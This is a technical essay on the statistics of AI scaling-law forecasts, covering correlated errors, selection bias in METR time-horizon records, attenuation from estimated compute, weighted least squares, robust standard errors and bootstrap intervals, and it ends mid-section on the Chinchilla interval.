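Models from one developer often have similar training data, methods and formatting habits, so they tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same test. METR saw a small example when it replaced its testing software and compared five models on both systems. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software, while the three Anthropic models showed no significant difference.

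If k models have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

Ten models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide less information about the average than two independent models. If a developer's models cover the whole range of compute, their shared error mostly moves the fitted line up or down, but if they are all near one end, it tilts the line. The textbook standard error assumes independent errors, so it needs a correction for clustering by developer.

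### Selecting the record holders

METR's trend uses models that set records, and a lucky measurement makes a record more likely. If three equally good models have independent, normal errors with standard deviation σ, the best measured result is on average 0.85σ too high. If the error in the log horizon has a standard deviation of 0.35, the record horizon is about 34 per cent too high. At 0.62, the figure for Opus 4.6, it is about 69 per cent too high. The bias in METR's data is smaller than this, since models that attempt the same tasks share some of their error. METR (2026) makes this point about comparisons between models, but still sees little value in distinguishing a model just below the record from one 20 per cent above it.

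A constant bias would leave the slope unchanged, but the bias grows if the newest measurements are noisier or the record is chosen from more models. In the example, this growth adds 0.23 to the rise in the log horizon. The total rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 5.2, so the slope is about 4 per cent too steep. Over one year at METR's doubling time, the same increase in bias would make the slope about 12 per cent too steep.

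Selection can have the opposite effect in a regression on compute. A model trained with little compute sets a record only if it does unusually well for that compute, while a model trained with far more can set one with an ordinary result. Keeping only the record holders therefore raises the low-compute end of the data and flattens the fitted line.

### When training compute is an estimate

A developer knows the compute of its own runs, but outsiders often have to estimate it from a model's size, its data or the hardware used. The conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem take the compute values as given. Suppose the true relation is y = a + m·x + e, where x is log compute, and the forecaster sees only w = x + u. The error u averages zero, has variance τ² and is unrelated to x and e. The covariance between w and y is then m·Var(x), and the variance of w is Var(x) + τ². With many models, the OLS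 slope therefore approaches

m·Var(x)/(Var(x) + τ²)

The fraction that multiplies m is the attenuation factor. It is always below 1, and adding more models with equally poor estimates does not change it.

With many runs at each of the five compute levels in the example, Var(x) is 2. If errors in the compute estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of 3, or 0.48 in base-10 logs, the attenuation factor is 0.90. For the fitted law with slope −0.05, this makes the forecast loss at 10²⁵ FLOP about 6 per cent too high. Attenuation is worse over a narrower range of compute. For models spread evenly over one and a half orders of magnitude, the same error gives a factor of 0.45, which reduces the fitted slope by more than half.

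This result depends on the error being unrelated to the true compute. If the analyst's figure is instead a best guess, and the true value scatters around it in a way unrelated to the guess, the OLS slope is unbiased. The uncertainty only adds variance of m²τ² around the line. A forecaster needs to know how the analyst made the estimates before correcting the slope.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tested the effects of errors in the predictor by altering the model sizes in the data of Hoffmann and colleagues. Random noise mainly increased the uncertainty and lowered the model-size exponent only slightly. Systematic errors had much larger effects. Adding a constant to every model's size, from minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters, moved the exponent from 0.20 to 0.48. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, so the same constant changed the small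 models by a far larger percentage than the large ones. An error in compute that is larger in percentage terms for small runs could change the slope of a forecast in the same way.

Attenuation also affects the time horizon, because task length is the predictor in METR's curve. METR estimated that 80 per cent of individual human timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. These errors flatten the curve of success against length, which raises the 50 per cent horizon of models near the end of the range and lowers 80 per cent horizons. To correct for this, METR added more noise in steps, refitted the curve each time and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36 per cent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80 per cent horizon by 9 per cent. The correction is very uncertain,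 and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent.

### Observational scaling laws

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which are fitted to existing public models instead of newly trained ones. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 models and reduced them to a few capability scores using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first component explained about 80 per cent of the variation. Within each family of models, capability rose roughly in a straight line with log compute, but the same amount of compute produced different levels of capability in different families. They then used a logistic curve to link the capability scores to performance on a harder task.

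Combining many benchmarks averages out some of their noise. Fitting a separate line to each family also lets the intercept absorb errors that affect the whole family equally. But the capability scores are still noisy, and because they are the predictor in the last step, attenuation can make the final curve too flat.

A separate line for each family is imprecise when the family has only two or three models. A hierarchical fit pulls each family's slope towards the average. If true slopes vary between families with variance ω² and a family's own estimate has sampling variance v, the fit keeps a share ω²/(ω² + v) of that family's deviation from the average. Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues took a related approach later in 2024, assuming that all families share a few underlying skills but differ in how efficiently they convert compute into them. Pooling also helped METR, whose predictions for task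 families left out of the fit were better with one steepness β for all models than with a separate β for each.

A forecaster may care more about the best models at each level of compute than about the average. Quantile regression can fit, for example, the line that 90 per cent of models fall below. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ(x) that depends on compute, this line is 1.28·σ(x) above the average line, so the gap widens when noise grows with compute. A model can be near the upper line because of good engineering or lucky measurement, and the fit does not separate these causes.

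### Compute or release date

A regression on release date avoids error in estimated compute, but it estimates total progress per year rather than the effect of compute. Suppose log capability is y = m·x + g·t plus a constant, where x is log compute, t is time and g is the yearly gain from better methods at fixed compute. If log compute at the frontier grows by k a year, a regression on date has slope mk + g. A regression on compute alone, across the same frontier models, has slope m + g/k. This second slope overstates the effect of compute because it includes all the progress in methods made while compute was growing.

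With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon grows by 0.85 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and that better methods account for half of that growth in the horizon. A regression on compute alone would predict that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 50. The true factor, with methods held fixed, would be about 7.

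The regression on date could also fail, because it assumes that spending on compute and progress in methods will both continue at their past rates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Those figures measure progress per day and don't separate out how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs. A forecaster can't distinguish the effect of compute from that of better methods using record-setting models alone if their compute rises steadily with their release dates. Isolating the effect of compute also requires smaller models released at about the same time and trained with similar methods.

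## Weighting the training runs

A forecaster who knows which runs are noisy can use weighted least squares (WLS) to give them less influence on the fitted line. With the right noise variances, WLS has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator, a guarantee that OLS loses when the noise is unequal. In practice the forecaster usually has to estimate the noise variances, and bad estimates can make the forecast worse than one from OLS.

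### Dividing by the noise

Suppose the forecaster knows the standard deviation σᵢ of each run's error eᵢ. Dividing the equation of the line by σᵢ gives

yᵢ/σᵢ = a·(1/σᵢ) + m·(xᵢ/σᵢ) + eᵢ/σᵢ

The rescaled error eᵢ/σᵢ has variance 1 for every run, and a and m are unchanged. The rescaled data therefore meet the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, so OLS on them is the best linear unbiased method. Any weighted sum of the original values is also a weighted sum of the rescaled ones, so no linear unbiased method can do better on the original data either. The rescaled regression has two predictors, 1/σᵢ and xᵢ/σᵢ, and no separate intercept.

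*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, describes the same step as multiplying each run's data by the square root of its weight, wᵢ = 1/σᵢ². Because WLS is OLS on rescaled data, it keeps many of OLS's properties, including exact intervals when the errors are normal. Aitken's generalised least squares handles correlated errors by using a matrix that removes the correlations and equalises the variances. It would suit models from one developer that share an error, if the forecaster knew how strong the correlation was.

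Write W for the sum of the wᵢ, x̄w for the weighted average of x, and Sw for Σwᵢ(xᵢ − x̄w)². WLS then multiplies run i's measured value by

kᵢ = wᵢ·(1/W + (x₀ − x̄w)(xᵢ − x̄w)/Sw)

and the variance of the forecast is 1/W + (x₀ − x̄w)²/Sw. The next table gives these multipliers for the five runs, with the target at 10²⁵ FLOP and the noise again measured in the natural log of the loss.

| Compute (FLOP) | OLS | WLS, case A | WLS, case B |
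|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | −0.8 | −0.08 | −3.17 |
| 10¹⁹ | −0.3 | −0.24 | 2.19 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | −0.57 | 1.29 |
| 10²¹ | 0.7 | −0.81 | 0.51 |
| 10²² | 1.2 | 2.70 | 0.17 |
| Forecast s.d. | 0.033 (A), 0.050 (B) | 0.011 | 0.022 |

In case A, where the noise halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the weights wᵢ are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16 : 64 : 256. The weighted centre of the data is about 10²¹·⁷ FLOP, compared with 10²⁰ unweighted, so the target is 3.3 decades away instead of five. The variance of the forecast is 8.4 times smaller than with OLS, which would need eight or nine runs at every scale to match it.

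In case B, the centre moves down to 10¹⁸·³ FLOP and the target is 6.7 decades away, but the low-noise small runs give such a precise slope that the variance still falls by a factor of 5. The largest run has little influence, with a multiplier of 0.17. This weighting is right if the line is exactly straight, but it makes a frontier forecast depend mostly on the small runs, which are furthest from the frontier.

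### Estimating the variances

Feasible WLS replaces the unknown variances with estimates. The forecaster fits the line by OLS, fits a variance function to the squared residuals, and uses its values to weight a second fit. A common choice of function is

log σ² = c + d·log C

Changing the constant c multiplies all the variances by the same factor, which doesn't move the fitted line, so only d matters. Using the natural log of the variance and the base-10 log of compute, d is −1.39 in case A, where the variance falls by a factor of 4 with each tenfold increase in compute, and +1.39 in case B, where it rises by the same factor.

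Five residuals are too few to estimate d. The natural log of a squared normal error has a variance of π²/2, or about 4.9, whatever the size of the noise. Even a forecaster who knew the five true errors would therefore estimate d with a standard error of √(4.9/10) = 0.70, a factor of 2 in variance per decade. Suppose the five runs are equally noisy and the estimate of d is off by one standard error. The largest run then gets 16 times the weight of the smallest or a sixteenth of it, and the standard deviation of the forecast is 24 or 38 per cent higher, respectively, than with OLS. If the estimate is off by two standard errors, the standard deviation is 1.8 or 2.5 times as high as with OLS.

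Real residuals are worse than this, because fitting has already moved the line towards the runs. In the earlier example where only the largest run has an error, OLS leaves a residual of exactly zero at the second-smallest run, and the log of zero is minus infinity. Skipping the variance function and weighting each run by the inverse of its own squared residual would give an enormous weight to the run that the first line happened to pass closest to, and each repetition would pull the line closer to that run.

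Repeated runs give better estimates, but only if there are enough of them. NIST's *Weighted Least Squares Regression*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, warns that weights estimated from a few repeats can damage the results "very badly and unpredictably", especially when they belong to the extreme values of x. For normal errors, the size of the damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster trains m seeds at each of many scales and weights each scale by 1/s², where s² is the variance among its own seeds. The variance of the forecast is then larger than with the true weights by a factor of

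(m − 3)/(m − 5)

Estimating the weights from seven seeds per scale doubles the variance of the fitted parameters compared with using the true noise variances. With twenty seeds, the increase is 13 per cent. With five or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer, because a few seeds occasionally agree closely by chance and their scale then gets far too much weight in the fit.

Fitting one variance function to all the repeats is much safer. The design suggested earlier for detecting unequal noise, with fifteen seeds at 10¹⁸ FLOP and fifteen at 10²⁰, gives d a standard error of about 0.28. If the noise is equal at every scale and the estimate of d is off by one standard error, the forecast's standard deviation is only about 5 per cent higher than with OLS.

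### Weights that are wrong but still help

Estimated variances don't have to be accurate to be useful. *A compromise criterion for weighted least squares estimates* (Bryan, Zhou and Li, 2024) shows exactly how wrong fixed weights can be before they lose their advantage over OLS. For any two runs, let R be the ratio of the larger true variance to the smaller. The forecaster's assumed ratio for the same two runs, taken in the same order, must lie between 1 and 2R − 1. If every pair of runs meets this condition, WLS is at least as precise as OLS for any set of compute levels. If some pair doesn't, there are compute levels for which WLS is less precise. Precision here is measured for the intercept and slope jointly, by the determinant of their covariance matrix, so the result doesn't guarantee an improvement at every target.

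The rule is lopsided in a helpful way. A forecaster who gets the order of the noise levels right can understate the differences as much as they like, and can overstate them by somewhat less than a factor of two in variance. Getting the order wrong is what breaks it. The running example behaves in the same way:

| Assumed change in error s.d. per decade | Forecast s.d., case A | Forecast s.d., case B |
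|---|---|---|
| None (OLS) | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Factor of 1.4, right direction | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Factor of 2, right direction (the truth) | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Factor of 4, right direction | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Factor of 2, wrong direction | 0.135 | 0.110 |

Assuming that the noise changes by a factor of 1.4 per decade, half the true strength on a logarithmic scale, captures most of the gain from weighting. A factor of 4 fails the rule because it implies a variance ratio of 16 between neighbouring runs, above the limit of 7, but it still beats OLS for these five runs and this target. Weights that change in the wrong direction with scale more than double the standard deviation in case B and quadruple it in case A.

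Based on their result, Bryan and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest rate of change in the noise that seems plausible. They also recommend adding a constant to all the assumed variances, which makes the weights more equal and cannot make a safe set of weights unsafe.

A forecaster could also use the data to decide between weighting and not weighting. *Generalized Automatic Least Squares* (2023) combines the OLS and WLS equations into one estimate that is, in large samples, at least as precise as either, even if the variance function is wrong. It also reports a 2017 proof by Romano and Wolf that WLS with a wrong variance function still gives valid inference if the standard errors allow for the remaining unequal noise. Both results need large samples, so a forecaster fitting a scaling law to five or ten runs can't rely on them.

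### How Porian and colleagues did it

The best worked example in the scaling-law literature concerns the optimal model size for a given compute budget, not the loss. Porian and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of up to twelve budgets, each double the one before. At each budget, they plotted loss against model size to find the size with the lowest loss.

They estimated the uncertainty in that size by adding random noise to every loss, with a standard deviation taken from their rule of thumb based on repeated seeds. They drew a smooth curve through the noisy losses, recorded the size at its minimum, and repeated this many times. The median of these sizes was their estimate of the best size, and the spread of the sizes' logarithms was the standard deviation for that budget. They then regressed the log of the best size on the log of compute, weighting each budget by the inverse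 of its squared standard deviation.

Porian and colleagues took two precautions against excessively large weights. They never let a standard deviation fall below a third of the average spacing between their model sizes, or about 12 per cent of model size. Without this floor, a budget whose curve had a sharp minimum by chance could have dominated the regression. They also dropped any budget for which more than half of the simulated minima fell at the edge of the range of model sizes. Otherwise, they discarded only the minima at the edge and increased the standard deviation to compensate.

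The same procedure would work for forecasting loss, with log loss in place of log model size. The procedure's weak point is the noise calibration, because the repeated seeds came only from the smaller models. The floor also helps here, because when it applies to every budget, all the weights are equal and the fit is OLS.

### Why the Huber loss is not a substitute

Hoffmann and colleagues limited the influence of bad runs with the Huber loss, mentioned earlier, which they applied to the residuals in log loss. For a residual r and a cutoff δ, it is

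r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ

The slope of the Huber loss equals the residual r up to the cutoff δ and is constant beyond it, so a run's influence on the fitted curve stops growing once |r| exceeds δ. In effect, the fit gives full weight to runs inside the cutoff and a weight of δ/|r| to runs outside it.

The Huber loss only partly corrects for unequal noise, because a run at a noisy scale can land close to the line by luck and get full weight. With many runs at each scale, each scale's weight is roughly proportional to the share of its errors that fall within δ. If δ is 0.01 in case B, that share is nearly 100 per cent at the smallest scale and 20 per cent at the largest. The smallest scale therefore gets 5 times the weight of the largest, while weighting by inverse variance would give it 256 times. A smaller δ narrows this gap, but even as δ approaches zero the weights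 follow 1/σ instead of 1/σ². A smaller δ also makes the fit less precise when the noise is equal and normal.

A Huber loss gives little protection against bad runs if its cutoff, δ, is too large. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits its curves with a Huber loss whose δ equals the standard deviation of the noise only when the data contain no trend. When the trend dominates, δ is large relative to the noise and the fit reduces to ordinary least squares.

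A related method assumes that the errors follow Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails allow for large residuals. Bryan and colleagues showed that in large samples this fit behaves, up to a constant factor, like WLS with safely understated weights. In their calculations for 1,000 observations, it was much more precise than OLS when variances differed widely and slightly less precise when they were nearly equal. However, it ignores what the forecaster knows about which scales are noisy, which is most of the information a small set of runs can provide.

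Scaling-law researchers have not settled on any of these objectives. Only 28 of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues describe their curve fitting. Seven papers in the survey use some form of Huber loss, and others use squared error in the loss, squared error in log loss, a smoothed absolute error or a formula of their own. The survey lists a weighted regression for only one paper, by Porian and colleagues. When Li and colleagues refitted three datasets with four objectives, the laws differed less than when they varied other choices, such as the learning rate, but the recommended amounts of training data still covered a wide range.

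### When the line is only approximate

All of these gains assume a straight line. If the true curve bends, the weights also determine which part of it the line fits best. The five exact losses from the OpenEuroLLM curve used earlier show this effect without any noise. The true curve gives a loss of 1.51 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but an OLS line through the logarithms of the five losses predicts 1.36. The case A weights, which favour the large runs, raise the prediction to 1.41, and the case B weights, which favour the small runs, lower it to 1.29.

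Correct inverse-variance weights can therefore make the forecast worse. If the noise follows case B and the losses follow this curve, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the log forecast is 0.117 for OLS and 0.158 for WLS. WLS removes more than half of the noise, but the bias it adds outweighs that reduction. In case A, WLS reduces both noise and bias, and the typical error falls from 0.110 to 0.072.

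*A Note on Parameter Estimation for Misspecified Regression Models with Heteroskedastic Errors* (Long, 2015) studies this problem for astronomers, who often know the error of each measurement but fit curves of the wrong shape. In one test, Long estimated the periods of 238 variable stars by fitting a sine wave to 20 brightness measurements of each. The fits gave the right period for 46 per cent of the stars with inverse-variance weights and 58 per cent with equal weights. Long showed that when the noise is unrelated to x, the best weights are 1/(σ² + Δ), where Δ grows with the misfit of the line. Bryan and colleagues recommend the same added constant for a different reason. When the noise changes with x, as it may in a scaling law, weighted fits generally converge to a different line from OLS, even with unlimited data, and Long counts this as a reason to prefer OLS.

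That preference makes sense for fitting the whole range of the data, but a frontier forecaster wants to predict one point far above that range. If the curve flattens smoothly, the large runs are the better guide to that point, which is a reason to favour them even if all the runs are equally noisy. When the noise is small, doing so adds little variance. With seed noise of 0.1 per cent in every run, the case A weights raise the standard deviation of the forecast from 0.16 to 0.29 per cent but reduce the bias from 10 to 7 per cent. They also reduce the error from badly tuned small models. The tuning shortfall that made the OLS forecast 3 per cent too low in the earlier example makes this one only 1.1 per cent too low.

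Some researchers already weight training runs in an all-or-nothing way. According to Li and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues dropped their smallest models before fitting, which amounts to giving those models a weight of zero.

But favouring the large runs cannot raise a straight-line forecast to 1.51. A line through the two largest runs alone predicts 1.43, and even the tangent to the curve at the largest run, which is the limit of this approach, predicts 1.45. A forecaster who suspects a bend should therefore fit a curve instead. Favouring the large runs also makes the forecast depend heavily on the largest one. If the largest model is 1 per cent worse than it could have been, the forecast is 2.7 per cent too high with the case A weights, compared with 1.2 per cent with OLS. Such a shortfall is plausible because the largest model is usually the most expensive to tune. A forecaster who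 weights the runs to allow for a bend should say so rather than present the weights as a correction for noise, because the usual WLS standard error is valid only if the weights match the variances.

### Choosing the weights

How strongly to weight the runs depends on how well the forecaster knows the variances. With fifteen or more seeds at each of two or more well-separated scales, a fitted variance function is good enough for weighted least squares (WLS), provided the forecaster sets a minimum variance. If the largest scale has no repeated runs, the forecaster should try several values for the noise there.

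With only a few repeats, or with noise figures borrowed from similar models, it may be clear whether the noise rises or falls with scale but uncertain by how much. It is then sensible to choose weights that assume a smaller change than the best guess. For example, if the best guess is that the noise's standard deviation changes by a factor of 2 for each tenfold increase in scale, the weights could assume a factor of 1.4. If the noise is in fact equal across runs, these weights make the forecast's standard deviation larger than equal weights would, by 24 per cent when they favour the large runs and 38 per cent when they favour the small ones.

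A forecaster who does not know which end is noisier should use OLS and focus on calculating an error bar that allows for unequal noise. A handful of residuals from single runs is not enough reason to use weights instead. However good the variance estimates are, the forecaster should check that the curve is straight on the chosen axis before using weights that favour the small runs.

Fitting the line both ways, as Long advises, also takes almost no extra work. If every run had the same 0.1 per cent noise, chance alone would make the OLS forecast and the forecast with case A weights differ by about 0.24 per cent. On the OpenEuroLLM curve they differ by 3.4 per cent, far too much for noise to explain, so the line has the wrong shape.

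## Putting an error bar on the forecast

A forecaster who keeps using OLS because the noise is poorly known still needs a standard error that allows for unequal noise. In case B, where the noise doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.030 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true standard error is 0.050. The true variance is Σhᵢ²σᵢ², and the forecaster knows the forecast weights hᵢ but not the variances σᵢ².

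### White's estimate and its small-sample versions

In 1980 the econometrician Halbert White proposed putting each run's own squared residual, eᵢ², in place of its unknown variance. For the forecast this gives

V = Σ hᵢ²·eᵢ²

A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of a variance, but the forecast needs only the weighted sum, and with many runs the errors in the separate terms average out. According to MacKinnon (2011), in *Thirty Years of Heteroskedasticity-Robust Inference*, econometricians believed for decades that they needed a good estimate of every variance before they could estimate the average. The square root of V is a robust standard error, which means that in large samples it is right whatever the pattern of variances, as long as the errors of different runs are independent.

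With few runs V is too small, because the fitted line has moved towards each run and shrunk its residual. If the noise is equal, eᵢ² averages (1 − pᵢ)σ², where pᵢ is the run's leverage. MacKinnon and White, in *Some Heteroskedasticity Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimators with Improved Finite Sample Properties*, compared several corrections. White's original now goes by the name HC0, and the corrected versions are:

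- HC1 multiplies V by n/(n − 2), as the textbook formula does with its own residuals.
- HC2 divides each eᵢ² by 1 − pᵢ, which makes the estimate right on average when the noise is equal.
- HC3 divides each eᵢ² by (1 − pᵢ)².

HC3 comes from the jackknife, which refits the line with one run left out at a time. Leaving out run i changes the forecast by hᵢeᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so HC3 is the sum of these squared changes.

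The next table applies all four to the five runs and the target of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each entry is the square root of the average variance estimate. The first column of figures assumes equal noise of 0.02 in log loss.

| | Equal noise | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard error | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Textbook | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| HC0 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| HC1 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
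| HC2 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| HC3 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.061 |

White's original correction makes the error bar less accurate in all three columns. In case B, the largest run accounts for over 90 per cent of the forecast's variance. Its error variance is 1,600 millionths, but its squared residual averages only 324 millionths. HC2 raises that average to 811 millionths and HC3 raises it to 2,027. Overall, HC2 is still 20 per cent too low because its correction assumes equal noise, while HC3 is 21 per cent too high. When the noise is equal, HC3 overstates the standard error by half.

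Simulations with more data give similar results. Long and Ervin (1998), in *Using Heteroscedasticity Consistent Standard Errors in the Linear Regression Model*, drew samples of 25 to 1,000 observations from artificial populations with several patterns of noise. With 50 observations or fewer, tests based on the textbook formula always did better than tests based on HC0, even when the noise was unequal. They recommend HC3 for samples of up to 250. They also advise against testing for unequal noise first and correcting only if the test is significant. That is good advice for scaling laws, because such tests can detect little with five or ten runs.

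HC3 can be too cautious or not cautious enough. In MacKinnon's simulations, a few extreme predictor values gave one or two observations very high leverage. There, tests based on HC3 rejected true hypotheses too often when the noise variance was the same for every observation and too rarely when it differed extremely. The problem faded only slowly as the sample grew.

A robust standard error also needs a larger multiplier than the usual one. *Robust Standard Errors in Small Samples* (Imbens and Kolesar, 2012) studied a comparison between 3 noisy observations and 27 others with half the noise, which resembles a scaling study with a few expensive runs and many cheap ones. Intervals of 1.96 standard errors, which should have contained the truth 95 per cent of the time, did so 77 per cent of the time with HC0 and 82 per cent with HC2. HC2 is exactly unbiased in that design, so its shortfall comes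 from the multiplier. Because the variance estimate depends mostly on the three noisy observations, the right multiplier is close to the one for two degrees of freedom, not 28.

Imbens and Kolesar recommend Bell and McCaffrey's method, which calculates the degrees of freedom from the positions of the data, assuming equal noise. For five runs and a target at 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives 1.8 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from the textbook's 3.18 to 4.9. The example's fitted law predicts a loss of 1.78 at the target. With typical case B residuals, the textbook 95 per cent interval for the line is 1.61 to 1.96. Using HC2 and the larger multiplier widens it to 1.46 to 2.17.

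More runs make the robust standard errors more accurate, but not the textbook one. With ten runs at each of the five scales in case B, HC0 is 4 per cent too low and HC3 is 2 per cent too high, while the textbook standard error is still 33 per cent too low.

A forecaster who has measured the noise with repeated seeds can put the measured variances into Σhᵢ²σᵢ² instead of using residuals. With only five scales, this is by far the best option, even if the noise of the largest run is a guess.

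### Four kinds of bootstrap

These formulas apply to a straight line. A curve with an irreducible loss has no exact formula for its standard error, so researchers usually bootstrap it. They fit the curve, build an artificial data set from the real one, refit the curve to the artificial data and record the new forecast. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the forecasts serves as a standard error and the middle 95 per cent as an interval. The kinds of bootstrap differ in how they build the artificial data.

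The pairs bootstrap builds each artificial data set by drawing n runs at random from the n real ones, with replacement, keeping each run's compute and loss together. Some runs appear more than once and others not at all. Noisy runs stay at their own scales, so the method doesn't assume the noise is the same at every scale. But it treats the compute levels as a random sample, even though the developer chose them. With five runs, about a third of the artificial data sets lack the largest run, and about a tenth contain only one or two distinct runs.

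McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) ran into this difficulty in a much larger study, *Fault-tolerant foundation models*. They trained language models of 8 million to 930 million parameters on simulated faulty hardware and resampled the runs 1,500 times for each fault rate. When a resample leaves out the largest models, no data constrain the curve at that end, and the fitted exponents vary widely. They therefore describe their intervals as conservative.

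The residual bootstrap keeps the compute levels fixed. It takes the residuals from the original fit, usually divides each by √(1 − pᵢ) to undo the shrinkage, and adds a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value. An error from the largest run can be assigned to the smallest, so the method assumes that noise is equal at every scale. The only assumption it drops from the textbook formula is that errors are normal. In case B it gives a standard error of about 0.03, about the same as the formula gives.

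The wild bootstrap also keeps the compute levels fixed, but it leaves each residual with its own run. It divides each residual by √(1 − pᵢ), then chooses with equal probability, separately for each run, whether to add it to the fitted curve or subtract it. Large residuals stay where they arose, so the noise can differ between scales in any way. For a straight line, the variance of the resulting forecasts is Σhᵢ²eᵢ²/(1 − pᵢ), which is HC2. Dividing the residuals by 1 − pᵢ instead gives HC3, and leaving them unscaled gives HC0.

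For a straight-line fit, then, the plain wild bootstrap is a slow way to calculate a robust standard error. MacKinnon finds it more useful for choosing the number by which to multiply the standard error. For each artificial data set, the forecaster computes a forecast and a robust standard error, then divides the change in the forecast by that standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios replace −1.96 and 1.96. No bootstrap works well for a very small study, though. With five data points, the five coin tosses have only 32 outcomes, each with a probability of 3.1 per cent, so the middle 95 per cent of the forecasts is their whole range.

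The cluster bootstrap handles runs whose errors are related, and works on groups of runs instead of single ones.

| Bootstrap | What varies | Assumption it drops | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Which runs are included | Equal noise, normal errors | Independent runs, randomly sampled compute levels |
| Residual | Which residual each run gets | Normal errors | Equal noise, independent runs |
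| Wild | The sign of each residual | Equal noise, normal errors | Independent runs |
| Cluster | Whole groups of runs, or one sign per group | Independence within a group | Independent groups, and a fair number of them |

All four also take the fitted formula as correct.

Bruwel, Hoek and colleagues (2026) had good reason to use the wild bootstrap in *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations*, because the noise in their data varied across compute budgets. They trained small transformers to build three-dimensional mathematical spaces out of tetrahedra, and fitted scaling laws to 63 runs with compute from 6 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At each compute budget they trained models of several sizes and fitted a quadratic to find the best one. The residual standard error of these fits ranged from 0.0013 to 0.015 and peaked at an intermediate budget. Each estimate comes from only a few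 runs, so part of this range must be due to chance. But a test only for a steady trend with compute would have missed the variation, since the correlation was just −0.2.

The residuals also had heavy tails, so Bruwel and colleagues used the wild bootstrap with leverage-corrected residuals as their main method and the residual bootstrap as a check. They estimated an exponent of 0.49 for the growth of the best model size with compute. The wild bootstrap gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.48 to 0.50, and the residual bootstrap, which spread the noisiest budget's errors over the other budgets, gave 0.47 to 0.51. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals for the irreducible loss, 0.71 to 0.86 and 0.70 to 0.85.

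They then repeated the analysis with cubic curves, without the smallest budget, without the largest budget, and with a different fitting method. The five estimates had a half-range of 0.02 for the exponent and 0.10 for the irreducible loss. Each half-range is larger than the distance from the corresponding estimate to either end of its wild bootstrap interval. Choices in the analysis therefore affected the estimates at least as much as noise did, and few scaling-law papers report the two effects separately.

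*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also uses a wild bootstrap, with 4,000 sets of random signs for each curve. It adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness but does not rescale the residuals for leverage. For a straight-line fit, that procedure would give the same spread as HC0, so its intervals are probably too narrow for curves with few points. The fitted constants also changed with the range of runs included in the fit, and the intervals don't account for that.

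### Runs that share errors

Unequal noise breaks one condition of the Gauss–Markov theorem, and correlated errors break another. If the errors of runs i and j have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the forecast gains a term

2ρ·hᵢhⱼ·σᵢσⱼ

A positive correlation between two runs increases the variance of the forecast when their weights have the same sign. In case B, a correlation of 0.5 between the two largest runs raises the true standard error from 0.050 to 0.056. A positive correlation between the smallest and largest runs lowers it, because their weights have opposite signs. HC0 to HC3 contain only the squared terms, so they do not account for these effects.

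Checkpoints from the same training run are the most common source of correlated errors. One run can supply dozens of measurements at different amounts of compute, all affected by the same seed and tuning mistakes. If ten checkpoints share their error completely, treating them as ten independent runs shrinks the reported standard error by a factor of about 3.2 without adding any information.

Checkpoint losses can also be too high on average. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is taken before this happens, so its loss is higher than that of a finished run with the same compute. Bruwel and colleagues therefore trained every combination of model and budget from scratch. They started all the runs from the same random key, so they also checked whether models of the same design had similar residuals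 at neighbouring budgets. The correlation was 0.02, which gives no sign that they did.

Models from one family share errors too. The cluster-robust standard error allows for this by adding up hᵢeᵢ within each family before squaring:

V = Σ over families (Σ hᵢeᵢ within the family)²

The squares of these sums include the cross terms between members of a family, whatever their correlations and variances. A matching version of the wild bootstrap tosses one coin per family to decide whether to flip the signs of all its residuals together. A pairs version draws whole families with replacement. Checkpoints are grouped by the training run they came from.

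These methods need a reasonable number of groups. MacKinnon reports that the wild cluster bootstrap works surprisingly well with few groups, but with models from four developers it has only 16 patterns of signs to draw from. With a single family, the formula fails because it always gives a standard error of zero. OLS residuals add up to zero and have no linear trend, so Σhᵢeᵢ over all the runs is exactly zero.

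### The Chinchilla interval

The best-known error bar in the scaling-law literature was wrong for a reason that has nothing to do with noise. With one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute. (Chinchilla is the model that they trained on the strength of their results.)

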